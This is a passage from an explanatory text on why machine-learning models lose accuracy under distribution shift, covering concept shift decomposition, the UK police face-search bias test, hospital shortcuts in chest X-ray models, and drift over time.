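In the flu example the last factor is 4.75, which raises the odds of flu for a patient with a cough from 0.42 to 2, and the probability from 30% to 67%. The clinic needs to know only how common flu is now, which it could learn by testing a small random sample of patients. This adjustment changes the calibration intercept and leaves the slope at 1, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

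The thyroid-cancer model's average predicted risk more than tripled at its second hospital, and label shift cannot explain the increase. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs among refractory patients would be the same at both hospitals, as would the distribution among other patients. The proportion of refractory patients was also almost the same, so the average predicted risk should hardly have changed.

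Other kinds of concept shift require new labels or new features, because the training data contain the wrong relation between inputs and labels. Analysts can't detect this problem from inputs alone. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) points out that measures of distance between two sets of inputs necessarily miss it.

A few labelled records from the population where a model will be used can help it adapt to concept shift. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, used a language model to turn census records into inputs for a small neural network. They trained the network on data from one American state and adjusted it with the labelled records of 32 people from another. In predicting who had public health insurance, the adjustment improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage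 points over 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points over the 500 worst pairs. The gain was larger where the concept shift was stronger.

New features help when the cause is something nobody recorded. Let $C$ be a missing feature, such as education. Then

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{c}P(Y\mid X,C=c)\,P(C=c\mid X).$$

Even if people with the same $X$ and $C$ have the same outcomes everywhere, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes when $C$ becomes more or less common among people with the same $X$. Recording $C$ and adding it to the model's inputs turns this concept shift into a covariate shift, so whether a change counts as concept shift depends on which inputs the model has.

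Another idea is to keep only the features that cause the outcome, in the hope that causal relations are more stable than mere correlations. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) tested this on many datasets. Models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the original setting and in new ones.

### Dividing a loss between shifts

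An organisation whose model does worse in use needs to know how much of the decline each shift caused, so that it can decide which remedy to pay for. In the example with young and old people, the error rose by 11 percentage points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard calculation, which changes the inputs first and then the outcomes. With the new mix of people but the error rates from training, the error would be 12.5%. The calculation therefore attributes 6 points of the rise to covariate shift and the other 5 to concept shift.

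An analyst could equally well change the error rates first. With the training mix and the error rates from use, the error would be 7.5%, so the analyst would attribute 1 percentage point of the increase to concept shift and 10 to covariate shift.

The two answers differ because a higher error among old people raises the overall error more when there are more old people. This joint effect adds 4 points (40 percentage points more old people, times 10 points more error), and each calculation assigns all of it to whichever change comes last. Zhang and colleagues average over every possible order. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, assigns 8 points to covariate shift and 3 to concept shift. Their method relies on importance weighting, so it needs training data for every kind of case that occurs in use.

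Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach. The relation between inputs and outcome can only be compared for inputs that occur in both training and use. Their method, distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), makes the comparison on an artificial *shared distribution* $S$, in which an input is common only if it is common in both:

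$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

For young people this gives $0.9\times0.5/1.4=0.321$, and for old people $0.1\times0.5/0.6=0.083$. Scaled to add up to 100%, the shares are 79.4% and 20.6%. DISDE then goes from training to use in three steps.

| Step | Old people | Error among them | Overall error | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10% | 20% | 6.50% | |
| Change to the shared mix | 20.6% | 20% | 8.09% | +1.59 |
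| Change to the error rates in use | 20.6% | 30% | 10.15% | +2.06 |
| Change to the mix in use | 50% | 30% | 17.50% | +7.35 |

Cai and colleagues link each step to a remedy. If the first change is large, cases that the model finds hard but that do appear in the training data are more common in use, so reweighting may be enough. If the second is large, the cause is concept shift, and developers need new labels or features. If the third is large, the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training, so developers should collect more of them, which in this example means collecting data on old people.

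To apply DISDE, analysts first train a classifier to predict, from a case's inputs alone, whether it came from training or use. If the two datasets are the same size, they then weight each training case by the classifier's probability that it came from use, and each case from use by the probability that it came from training. Cases that the classifier confidently places in the correct dataset therefore receive little weight. These weights cannot exceed 1 before rescaling, whereas $q(x)/p(x)$ has no limit. The method requires labelled cases from the deployment, though fewer than training a new model would. It works only for scores that are averages over individual cases, which excludes the AUROC.

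DISDE gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the choice of shared distribution. Cai and colleagues list alternatives. Making $s(x)$ proportional to the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, for instance, would reduce the concept shift term in the example from 2.06 to 1.67 points. They report that the choice made little difference to their conclusions on real data. The last step also mixes the two kinds of shift, since it uses the error rates from the deployment. Of its 7.35 points, 2.94 would disappear if the error rate among old people had stayed at 20%. New labels may therefore be useful even when the concept shift term is small.

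DISDE does not apply if training and use have no inputs in common, because there is then no shared distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift does not work where either distribution has no data. It proposes pairing training inputs with similar inputs from use and comparing the outcomes within pairs. This method always gives a number, but it can count ordinary differences between similar people as concept shift. For example, if everyone in training is 40 and everyone in use is 50, the paired outcomes may differ only because of age.

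### Three tests with known causes

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts they had constructed, so they knew the right answers. They trained a random forest on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict who was employed, and deliberately left out education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so the omission created a concept shift between the two states. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.29 points of the drop to concept shift, and 0.78 and 1.35 points to the two covariate terms. The standard errors were between 0.7 and 1 point, so only the concept shift term was clearly different from zero. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

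DISDE correctly identified the kind of shift, but it can't show which feature is missing. An analyst who did not already know it was education would have had to guess.

Two other tests varied the ages of people in the training data. In the first, the training data included nobody over 25. Accuracy on the general population was 66%, and DISDE attributed almost the whole loss, 17.2 points, to cases that were rare or absent in training. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In the second, the training data included people of all ages but too many under 25. Reweighting these data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

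The second age test shows that analysts should not choose remedies mechanically. The term for rare or absent cases was again the largest, at 5.15 points, compared with 2.03 for the term that reweighting is meant to address. If the largest term determined the remedy, the developers should have collected new data, yet reweighting worked very well. Cai and colleagues call the division between the two covariate terms somewhat arbitrary.

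### Which shift does the most damage

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used DISDE to find out which kind of naturally occurring shift is most common. They studied *tabular data* (records in rows and columns). Three of their five datasets came from the US census, and the others covered taxi rides and road accidents. They trained models on data from one place and tested them on data from another, and accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of places. In 87% of these pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop. The table shows the seven examples they examined most closely.

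| Task | Training → use | Accuracy lost (points) | Due to concept shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
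| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income (constructed) | Mostly young → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column measures how well a model's accuracy in the original setting predicts its accuracy in the new one, across 22 algorithms with many configurations each. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. Original accuracy predicted new accuracy much less well in the five examples where concept shift dominated than on the rebuilt ImageNet, where models kept the same ranking.

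Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause most of these concept shifts. The income example supports this, because adding a feature for how well people speak English reduced the loss between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1.

Special training methods did not solve the problem. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) trains a model for the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. Its results varied greatly with its settings, and methods designed for fairness or for rare outcomes did about as well as ordinary boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Liu and colleagues later expanded the testbed to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. They again found that concept shift was the most common kind and that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

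One likely reason is that the worst case a method is designed for differs from the shift that occurs. In a talk on this work, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong reported that the worst-case distributions in distributionally robust optimization (DRO) did not resemble the real target states. Across 10,000 DRO models, the type of model mattered more than the robustness settings.

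A method can also reduce one kind of shift and create another. A technique called DANN trains a neural network to represent images from two sources similarly. Cai and colleagues applied it to classifying land use in satellite images from before 2013 and from 2016 onwards. Compared with ordinary training, DANN reduced the loss from covariate shift in the network's representation from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the loss from concept shift rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the model was no better overall.

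Five datasets are a narrow basis for the claim that concept shift is the most prevalent kind. Many of the 169 pairs share a training location and a task, so they amount to far fewer than 169 independent pieces of evidence. They also include only large losses, so they can't show which shift is most common when losses are small or absent. In the only example of change over time, concept shift accounted for 13% of the loss, which is weak support for extending the finding to drift. Liu and colleagues also compared demographic groups in five older benchmarks and found that models trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best models for the smallest group, which suggests little concept shift. They also expect less concept shift in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

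The evidence does support a narrower conclusion, that concept shift is the most likely main cause when a model with a few social and economic features loses a lot of accuracy in a new place. Zeng's team reported many more pairs, but their study used the same three census tasks and had some of the same authors, so it is not an independent check.

TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, is more varied, with 15 tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. They tested 19 methods on it. The loss of accuracy ranged from 1.25 points for predicting income in a new region to 34.5 points for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly. The loss tended to be larger when the outcome's frequency changed more (correlation 0.71), but it had no clear relation to their measures of covariate or concept shift.

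The two findings don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in $P(Y)$, whatever happens to $P(X\mid Y)$, and concept shift often changes $P(Y)$ as well. If people with the same job and education earn less in Puerto Rico, high incomes will also be less common there. Concept shift could therefore be the underlying cause of the correlation. The correlation also depends heavily on a few tasks, since the four with the largest change in outcome frequency were also the four with the largest losses. Finally, TableShift measured how far each distribution had moved, while DISDE measures how much accuracy was lost as a result, and a large change can leave a particular model's accuracy intact.

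The studies also chose different shifts. Liu's team mostly trained models in one place and tested them in another, while TableShift often left a whole category of people out of training. In its public health insurance task, it trained models on people without disabilities and tested them on people with disabilities. If disability counts as an input, no one in the training data has the same set of inputs as anyone in use, so researchers can't separate concept shift from covariate shift without further assumptions.

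TableShift is also a poor guide to how often shifts reduce accuracy, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks in which good ordinary models lost accuracy. For example, they first split the data on sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) by hospital, found no loss, and split it by length of stay instead.

The two studies agree on training methods. No method in TableShift consistently beat boosted trees. Robust methods narrowed the gap in accuracy between the original and new settings, but only by lowering accuracy in the original setting.

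## Groups and settings that the training data leave out

A model can work well even for people its training data leave out, as Liu and colleagues found when they compared demographic groups. Leaving out people or places causes errors when they differ from those included in a way that matters for the prediction.

### Small numbers and small shares

Suppose a clinic wants to predict whether patients with a certain symptom have a disease. The true probability is 20% in a majority group and 40% in a minority group, and 90% of the training data come from the majority.

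If the model estimates a separate probability for each group, the estimate for the minority is noisy. An estimate from $n$ patients has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true risk. If $p$ is 40%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points for 100 minority patients and 15.5 for 10. With only 10, the model could easily put their risk at 25% or 55%. Training on more minority patients would fix this.

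If the model can't distinguish the groups, it has to give everyone the same probability $\theta$. Training chooses the value with the smallest average loss. For squared error, leaving out the part that no choice of $\theta$ affects, this loss is

$$0.9(\theta-0.2)^2+0.1(\theta-0.4)^2,$$

which is smallest at $\theta=0.22$. The prediction is then wrong by 2 points for the majority and 18 points for the minority. A prediction of 30% would be wrong by 10 points for both groups, but it would nearly triple the average loss, from 0.0036 to 0.01. Collecting a million patients in the same proportions would still give 22%. Only a larger share of minority patients, or an input that separates the groups, would change the answer.

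Separating the groups makes the estimates noisier, so it helps only if there are enough examples. Here, eight minority patients are enough for a separate estimate to have a smaller expected squared error than the shared 22%. Real models have many inputs and need far more examples, because each combination of inputs may require its own estimate. Most real models also fall between fully shared and fully separate estimates, learning some patterns from everyone and some from each group.

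### One threshold for different groups

Many systems use a threshold to turn a score into a decision. A face search, for example, compares a photograph with every face in a database, gives each pair a similarity score and returns the faces that score above the threshold. NIST points out that such a system normally uses one fixed threshold because it cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. If the algorithm tends to give pairs of strangers higher similarity scores in one group than in another, the same threshold produces more false matches in the first group. This might happen if the training data contained too few faces from that group for the algorithm to learn which features distinguish its members.

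Small differences in scores can cause large differences in error rates. Suppose the highest score any stranger gets in a search follows a bell curve, and one group's curve lies half a standard deviation above the other's. A threshold two standard deviations above the lower group's average gives false matches in 2.3% of that group's searches and 6.7% of the other's. Raising the threshold by one more standard deviation reduces the rates to 0.13% and 0.62%. This shrinks the difference between the groups from 4.4 percentage points to 0.5, but increases the ratio from about three to nearly five.

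### The UK police face search

Police in the United Kingdom use an algorithm from Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, running around 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025), a test commissioned by the Home Office (the interior ministry), measured the algorithm's errors by ethnic group, sex and age.

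The Laboratory used photographs of 401 people recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Some photographs imitated custody pictures, and others were selfies or ordinary pictures from a smartphone or digital camera. The test database held about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the person. In 3,914 searches it did not, so any match was false. The false positive rate is the percentage of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one face above the threshold.

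| Threshold | Correct match found | False positives: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where that person was in the database. The differences between groups therefore arise mainly when the person is not in the database.

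At a threshold of 0.80, the average for Black subjects combines very different rates for women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). The rate for white subjects has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as it would if only one person were affected, so ratios such as "a hundred times more often" are very imprecise. The gap between Black women and white subjects is not in doubt, because the 9.9% rate has a standard error of 2.6 points, even though it is based on only 60 women. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). The Laboratory analysed age and ethnicity separately, so if the Black women in the sample were younger than the white women, age could explain some of the gap.

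Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches, but the algorithm then found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. Generally higher similarity scores would explain why Asian subjects had more false matches and fewer misses than white subjects. They can't explain why Black subjects had more of both errors. A separate threshold for each group would therefore not have equalised both error rates.

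A false match harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect, not the unknown person in the photograph. To estimate who would be affected, the Laboratory reweighted its searches to match the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be the subject of about 1% of searches but 9% of the top-ranked false matches, compared with 69% of searches and 29% of those false matches for White men.

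None of these figures measures the error rate in police work. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, while police often search with stills from security cameras or doorbells. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, and each additional face increases the chance of an accidental resemblance. The demographic mix also differs, since Black women made up a sixth of the test database but only about 1% of the arrests in the Laboratory's figures.

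The threshold the police use is not public. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the algorithm finds the true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the Laboratory's table, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reach 99%, which suggests that the police setting is in the range where the groups differ most. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the proportion of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

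The published figures don't show what caused that fall. On the Laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only 7 points. Either most of the leads that disappeared were wrong, or real police photographs are so much poorer that correct matches also fell below the threshold.

In its reply to the test, the Home Office accepted that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It stressed that matches are intelligence, not evidence, and that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check them. It had also bought a replacement algorithm that it said could run without significant differences between groups, and had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, adds that the Home Office had seen draft findings in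 March 2024. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

It is unclear how well the manual checks work. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases. The checks evidently catch some errors, but the algorithm's error rates still matter.

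The test does not show that training data caused the differences. The Laboratory examined a finished commercial product and reported nothing about the faces Cognitec had used to train it. A shortage of Black women among those faces would explain the result, but the way cameras expose darker skin or the algorithm's design might also explain it. To identify the cause, someone would have to train the same algorithm on different mixes of faces and compare the errors.

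Results for other software don't settle the matter either. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that upgrades since the tested version had greatly reduced bias, but an upgrade can change both the training data and the method. The Laboratory also tested an algorithm for live video. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no statistically significant differences at the two higher of three thresholds. Large differences are therefore not inevitable, although the comparison used lists of at most 18,000 faces. Shorter lists produce fewer false matches, which makes differences harder to detect.

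### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A model can also fail in a new setting because it has learned to recognise where its data came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana for external validation.

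Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined data therefore came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Networks trained on one hospital had scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH, so combining the data hardly improved pneumonia detection at either. The combined score was high largely because the network could tell the two hospitals apart. The network scored 0.815 on images from Indiana.

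A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

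To test whether networks use such clues to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the proportion of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
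| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored at the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana, all four unbalanced networks scored worse than the balanced one. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because their scores at the training hospitals rose even though the lungs were no easier to read. How much worse they did in Indiana is much less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. For the most unbalanced network, the 95% confidence interval for its Indiana score runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

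The same problem can occur within one hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could identify perfectly which of the two an image came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of scanner helped predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through the images themselves. A test on a random split would not have revealed the problem.

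Some of the difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH probably came from the labels. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. That doesn't weaken the evidence for the shortcut, because a network can exploit a difference in labelling as easily as a difference in disease.

### When more data helps and when it hurts

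The obvious remedy for a failure like this is to add training data from the new hospital. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this remedy on four public collections of chest X-rays totaling about 650,000 images. For each of nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, they trained one network on one hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They then tested both networks on images from both hospitals.

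The measure was *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images: those of patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data reduced this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. The conditions favoured the added data, because the test included images from the second hospital and the original network had been trained without any.

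Compton and colleagues attribute most of these losses to the shortcut that Zech's team found, in which a model uses the hospital to guess whether a patient has the disease. If one hospital has more disease than the other, this guess is right for its sick patients and the other hospital's healthy patients, and wrong for everyone else. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose among patients for whom the guess was right and fell among the rest. Learning more about the disease itself would not be expected to lower accuracy for any group.

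Extra data nearly always helped networks detect enlarged hearts but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, even though the rates of both conditions differed greatly between hospitals. An enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network may rely less on the shortcut. The pneumonia networks were also poor to begin with, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16%. Accuracy depends on the threshold, so a better threshold might have changed some of the comparisons. The 43% is also not a general estimate of how often extra data do harm.

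Adding a hospital changes both the amount of data and its mix. To separate these effects, Compton and colleagues cut the combined data down to the size of the original set, so that images from the second hospital replaced some of the first hospital's. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of comparisons, so part of the benefit of a second hospital had come from having more images. The new mix still helped in the other 49%.

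Another remedy is to discard images until the disease is equally common at each hospital, so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease. In Zech's experiment, the balanced network did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. Compton and colleagues found that balancing often helped but sometimes gave lower worst-group accuracy than the unbalanced data from one or both hospitals. Balancing discards images from which the network might have learned about the disease. It also equalises only the frequency of the label, so other differences between hospitals remain.

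Even the 2018 results give some support for combining data from different hospitals. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained on one. The improvement is uncertain because there were so few cases of pneumonia there, but it suggests that a network can learn a shortcut and still benefit from a second source. Developers can't tell from the combined score whether the network has benefited, because the shortcut raises that score too. They need to test within each hospital and on at least one hospital that contributed no training data.

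Whether more data helps therefore depends on why the model fails. More examples from a rare group reduce noise, and raising the group's share makes a shared model fit it better, though usually at the expense of fit for everyone else, as with density sampling in the census experiment. Data from a new source may do neither if the outcome occurs at a different rate there and the model can distinguish cases by source.

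### Whether broad pretraining removes the problem

Developers now often start with a model already trained on a very large and varied collection of data, a step called *pretraining*, and then adapt it to their task with a smaller labelled dataset. Pretraining can partly make up for gaps in the smaller dataset, because a model that has already learned useful features from similar cases can need fewer labelled examples of a rare group. But developers still have to choose a threshold, and pretraining doesn't remove a link between hospital and disease from the labelled data.

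The X-ray experiments support this, since both teams' networks learned the shortcut even though they had been pretrained on ImageNet. Compton and colleagues found that networks trained only to predict disease often represented images in a way that perfectly separated hospitals they had never seen. Rich features can therefore make both the disease and the source of an image easier to recognise.

Local data remain useful even for models pretrained on text. In the study by Zeng's team, a few labelled census records from the new state improved predictions. A language model's pretraining text may contain a good deal about Louisiana without showing how the people in a particular dataset differ from those in Nebraska.

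These experiments are a limited test of the objection. ImageNet consists of everyday photographs, so it gave the networks little exposure to X-rays, and the census records were all American and in English. Today's largest models are trained on far broader collections, so these results cannot show how much worse such models do in less common languages, dialects or regions. A fair test would give the same model equivalent tasks in each language or dialect and have native speakers check the translations, because a poor translation can make a task harder even for a model that handles the language well.

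## How models lose accuracy over time

Even data that cover every group and setting describe only the period they come from. Using a model later relies on the second premise, that the patterns in the data persist. A model has *temporal stability* to the extent that it performs as well on later data as it did in its developers' tests.

Drift can be gradual, sudden or recurring. Hairstyles change gradually, so a model that uses them to tell men from women in photographs slowly gets worse. The law can change in a day, as it did when the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Courts had deferred to federal agencies under that precedent for four decades, so models trained on earlier legal texts were suddenly wrong on that point. Flu is common in winter and rare in summer, so the drift in a clinic's data recurs every year.

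The type of drift affects which old data are still useful. Under gradual drift, last year's data are only slightly out of date. After a sudden change, all the earlier data may be misleading, and there are few newer examples to replace them. Under recurring drift, data from last winter may be more useful in December than data from August.

Drift has four main causes. The world changes, organisations change how they record it, adversaries adapt to the model, and the model's own use alters the data.

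### Measuring the effect of a changing world

A *temporal drift matrix* shows how quickly models lose accuracy. Researchers divide a dataset into periods, train a model on the data up to each period $i$, and test every model on every period $j$. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the score on period $j$ of the model trained up to period $i$. Some researchers train on period $i$ alone. The accuracies in this example are invented.

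| Training data up to | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| 2021 | 90% | 89% | 81% |
| 2022 | 90% | 89% | 84% |

The oldest model's accuracy falls by 12 points in two years, and its age explains only 6 of them. Even a model trained on data up to 2022 gets just 84% of the 2022 cases right, so the other 6 points are due to those cases being harder.

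*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) summarises each matrix by its *decay*, the average score on the last training period (the diagonal) minus the average score on later periods. In the example, the decay is 87.7 − 81.7 = 6 points. The paper compares the decay of many types of neural network on three datasets.

The first dataset contained 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task was to predict each person's sex. Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate on the last training period, at about 92.8%, but also lost the most accuracy, falling to about 79% on later years. A small multilayer perceptron, which treats the image as a plain list of pixels, fell from 69.3% to 62.3%. Pretrained networks, unchanged except for a new final layer, lost between 7.9 and 10.4 percentage points.

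Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a network accurate within a period are the first to stop being informative. On the portraits, the convolutional networks concentrated on details around the eyes, while the perceptron used the whole picture. But the convolutional networks were 17 points more accurate than the perceptron on later years. The perceptron also had less accuracy to lose, because guessing gets about half of the portraits right. The convolutional networks lost about 32% of their advantage over guessing, and the perceptron lost about 37%. Choosing the perceptron for its stability would have been a mistake, except perhaps for the most distant years, when every network was close to guessing.

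The second dataset contained Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the task was to predict the star rating from the text. Networks that read the words in order started with the lowest error, but their error grew fastest. Their average error on later reviews was still about 0.82, slightly lower than the roughly 0.84 for a network that ignored word order.

On the third dataset, titles and abstracts of scientific papers, the main types of network lost about 3 points each. They all used word representations from a language model published in 2019, which had probably already learned much of the vocabulary of the "future" papers. One pretrained network, DeBERTa-v3, was the steadiest on the reviews but one of the two least steady on the abstracts. The networks also differed in size, and on the portraits the smallest versions of several types lost less than the larger ones. The comparison therefore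 doesn't show that any type of network is reliably stable.

### When an organisation records data differently

A model can also lose accuracy when an organisation changes how it records data, even if its patients or customers stay the same. A hospital might introduce a new form, send blood tests to a slower laboratory or let nurses complete their notes later in the day.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained the models or changed their decision thresholds in that time. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Each cell of the table gives the figures from validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that, in that order.

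| System and what it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| C: a diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
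| D: a bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

All four systems came to overestimate risk on average, and their predictions became too extreme. System A's intercept of −0.36 means that patients' actual odds of intensive care were about 30% lower than predicted, if the intercept was calculated in the usual way. These problems were hard to detect from the AUROC, which fell by only 0.01 for Systems A and B in the first six months, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13.

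Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently deteriorated before discrimination. Systems A and B support this, but System D does not. System D's AUROC fell by 0.07, the most of the four. It fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when the confidence interval for its calibration slope (0.88 to 1.02) still included the ideal value of 1. System C's AUROC fell by so little that the change could be due to chance.

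Kopanitsa looked for causes by comparing each system's calibration slope over time with changes in its patients and data. Missing inputs and late data were much more closely associated with the decline than demographics were. For System A, the standardised coefficients, which put the indicators on a common scale, were −0.42 for missing inputs, −0.35 for late data and −0.05 for demographics. The coefficient for demographics was close to zero in all four systems. For System D, the best indicator was a change in which inputs were available (−0.37). Late data had no clear effect for System C. In the combined analyses, indicators of data problems explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for indicators of a changing population.

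In Systems A and B, recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes were increasingly missing from the inputs. Late data could make predictions too extreme if the model treats an old measurement as current. A patient whose blood pressure was dangerously low twelve hours ago has often improved since, but the model would still assign the risk for the old reading.

The study has serious limits. It has a single author and covers four systems in one organisation, and because the systems are anonymous, outsiders can't easily check the results. It also excluded any system that had been retrained or adjusted, so it doesn't show how systems perform when they are maintained. Data problems and miscalibration both grew over time, so they would be correlated even if something else, such as a new treatment, had caused the miscalibration. The main combined analysis adjusted for a steady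 trend, which only partly solves this problem. Demographics are also a crude measure of a changing population, because patients of the same age and sex can be much sicker than before. The study is good evidence that an unchanged model can lose calibration within months, but much weaker evidence that missing and late data were the cause.

### When adversaries adapt

Criminals have a reason to make their next attack look different from those in a model's training data. Some malicious software receives instructions from its operators through web addresses. To stop defenders from blocking these addresses, the software uses an algorithm to generate thousands of new domain names, such as "vutotoid". Security companies train models to distinguish these names from legitimate ones.

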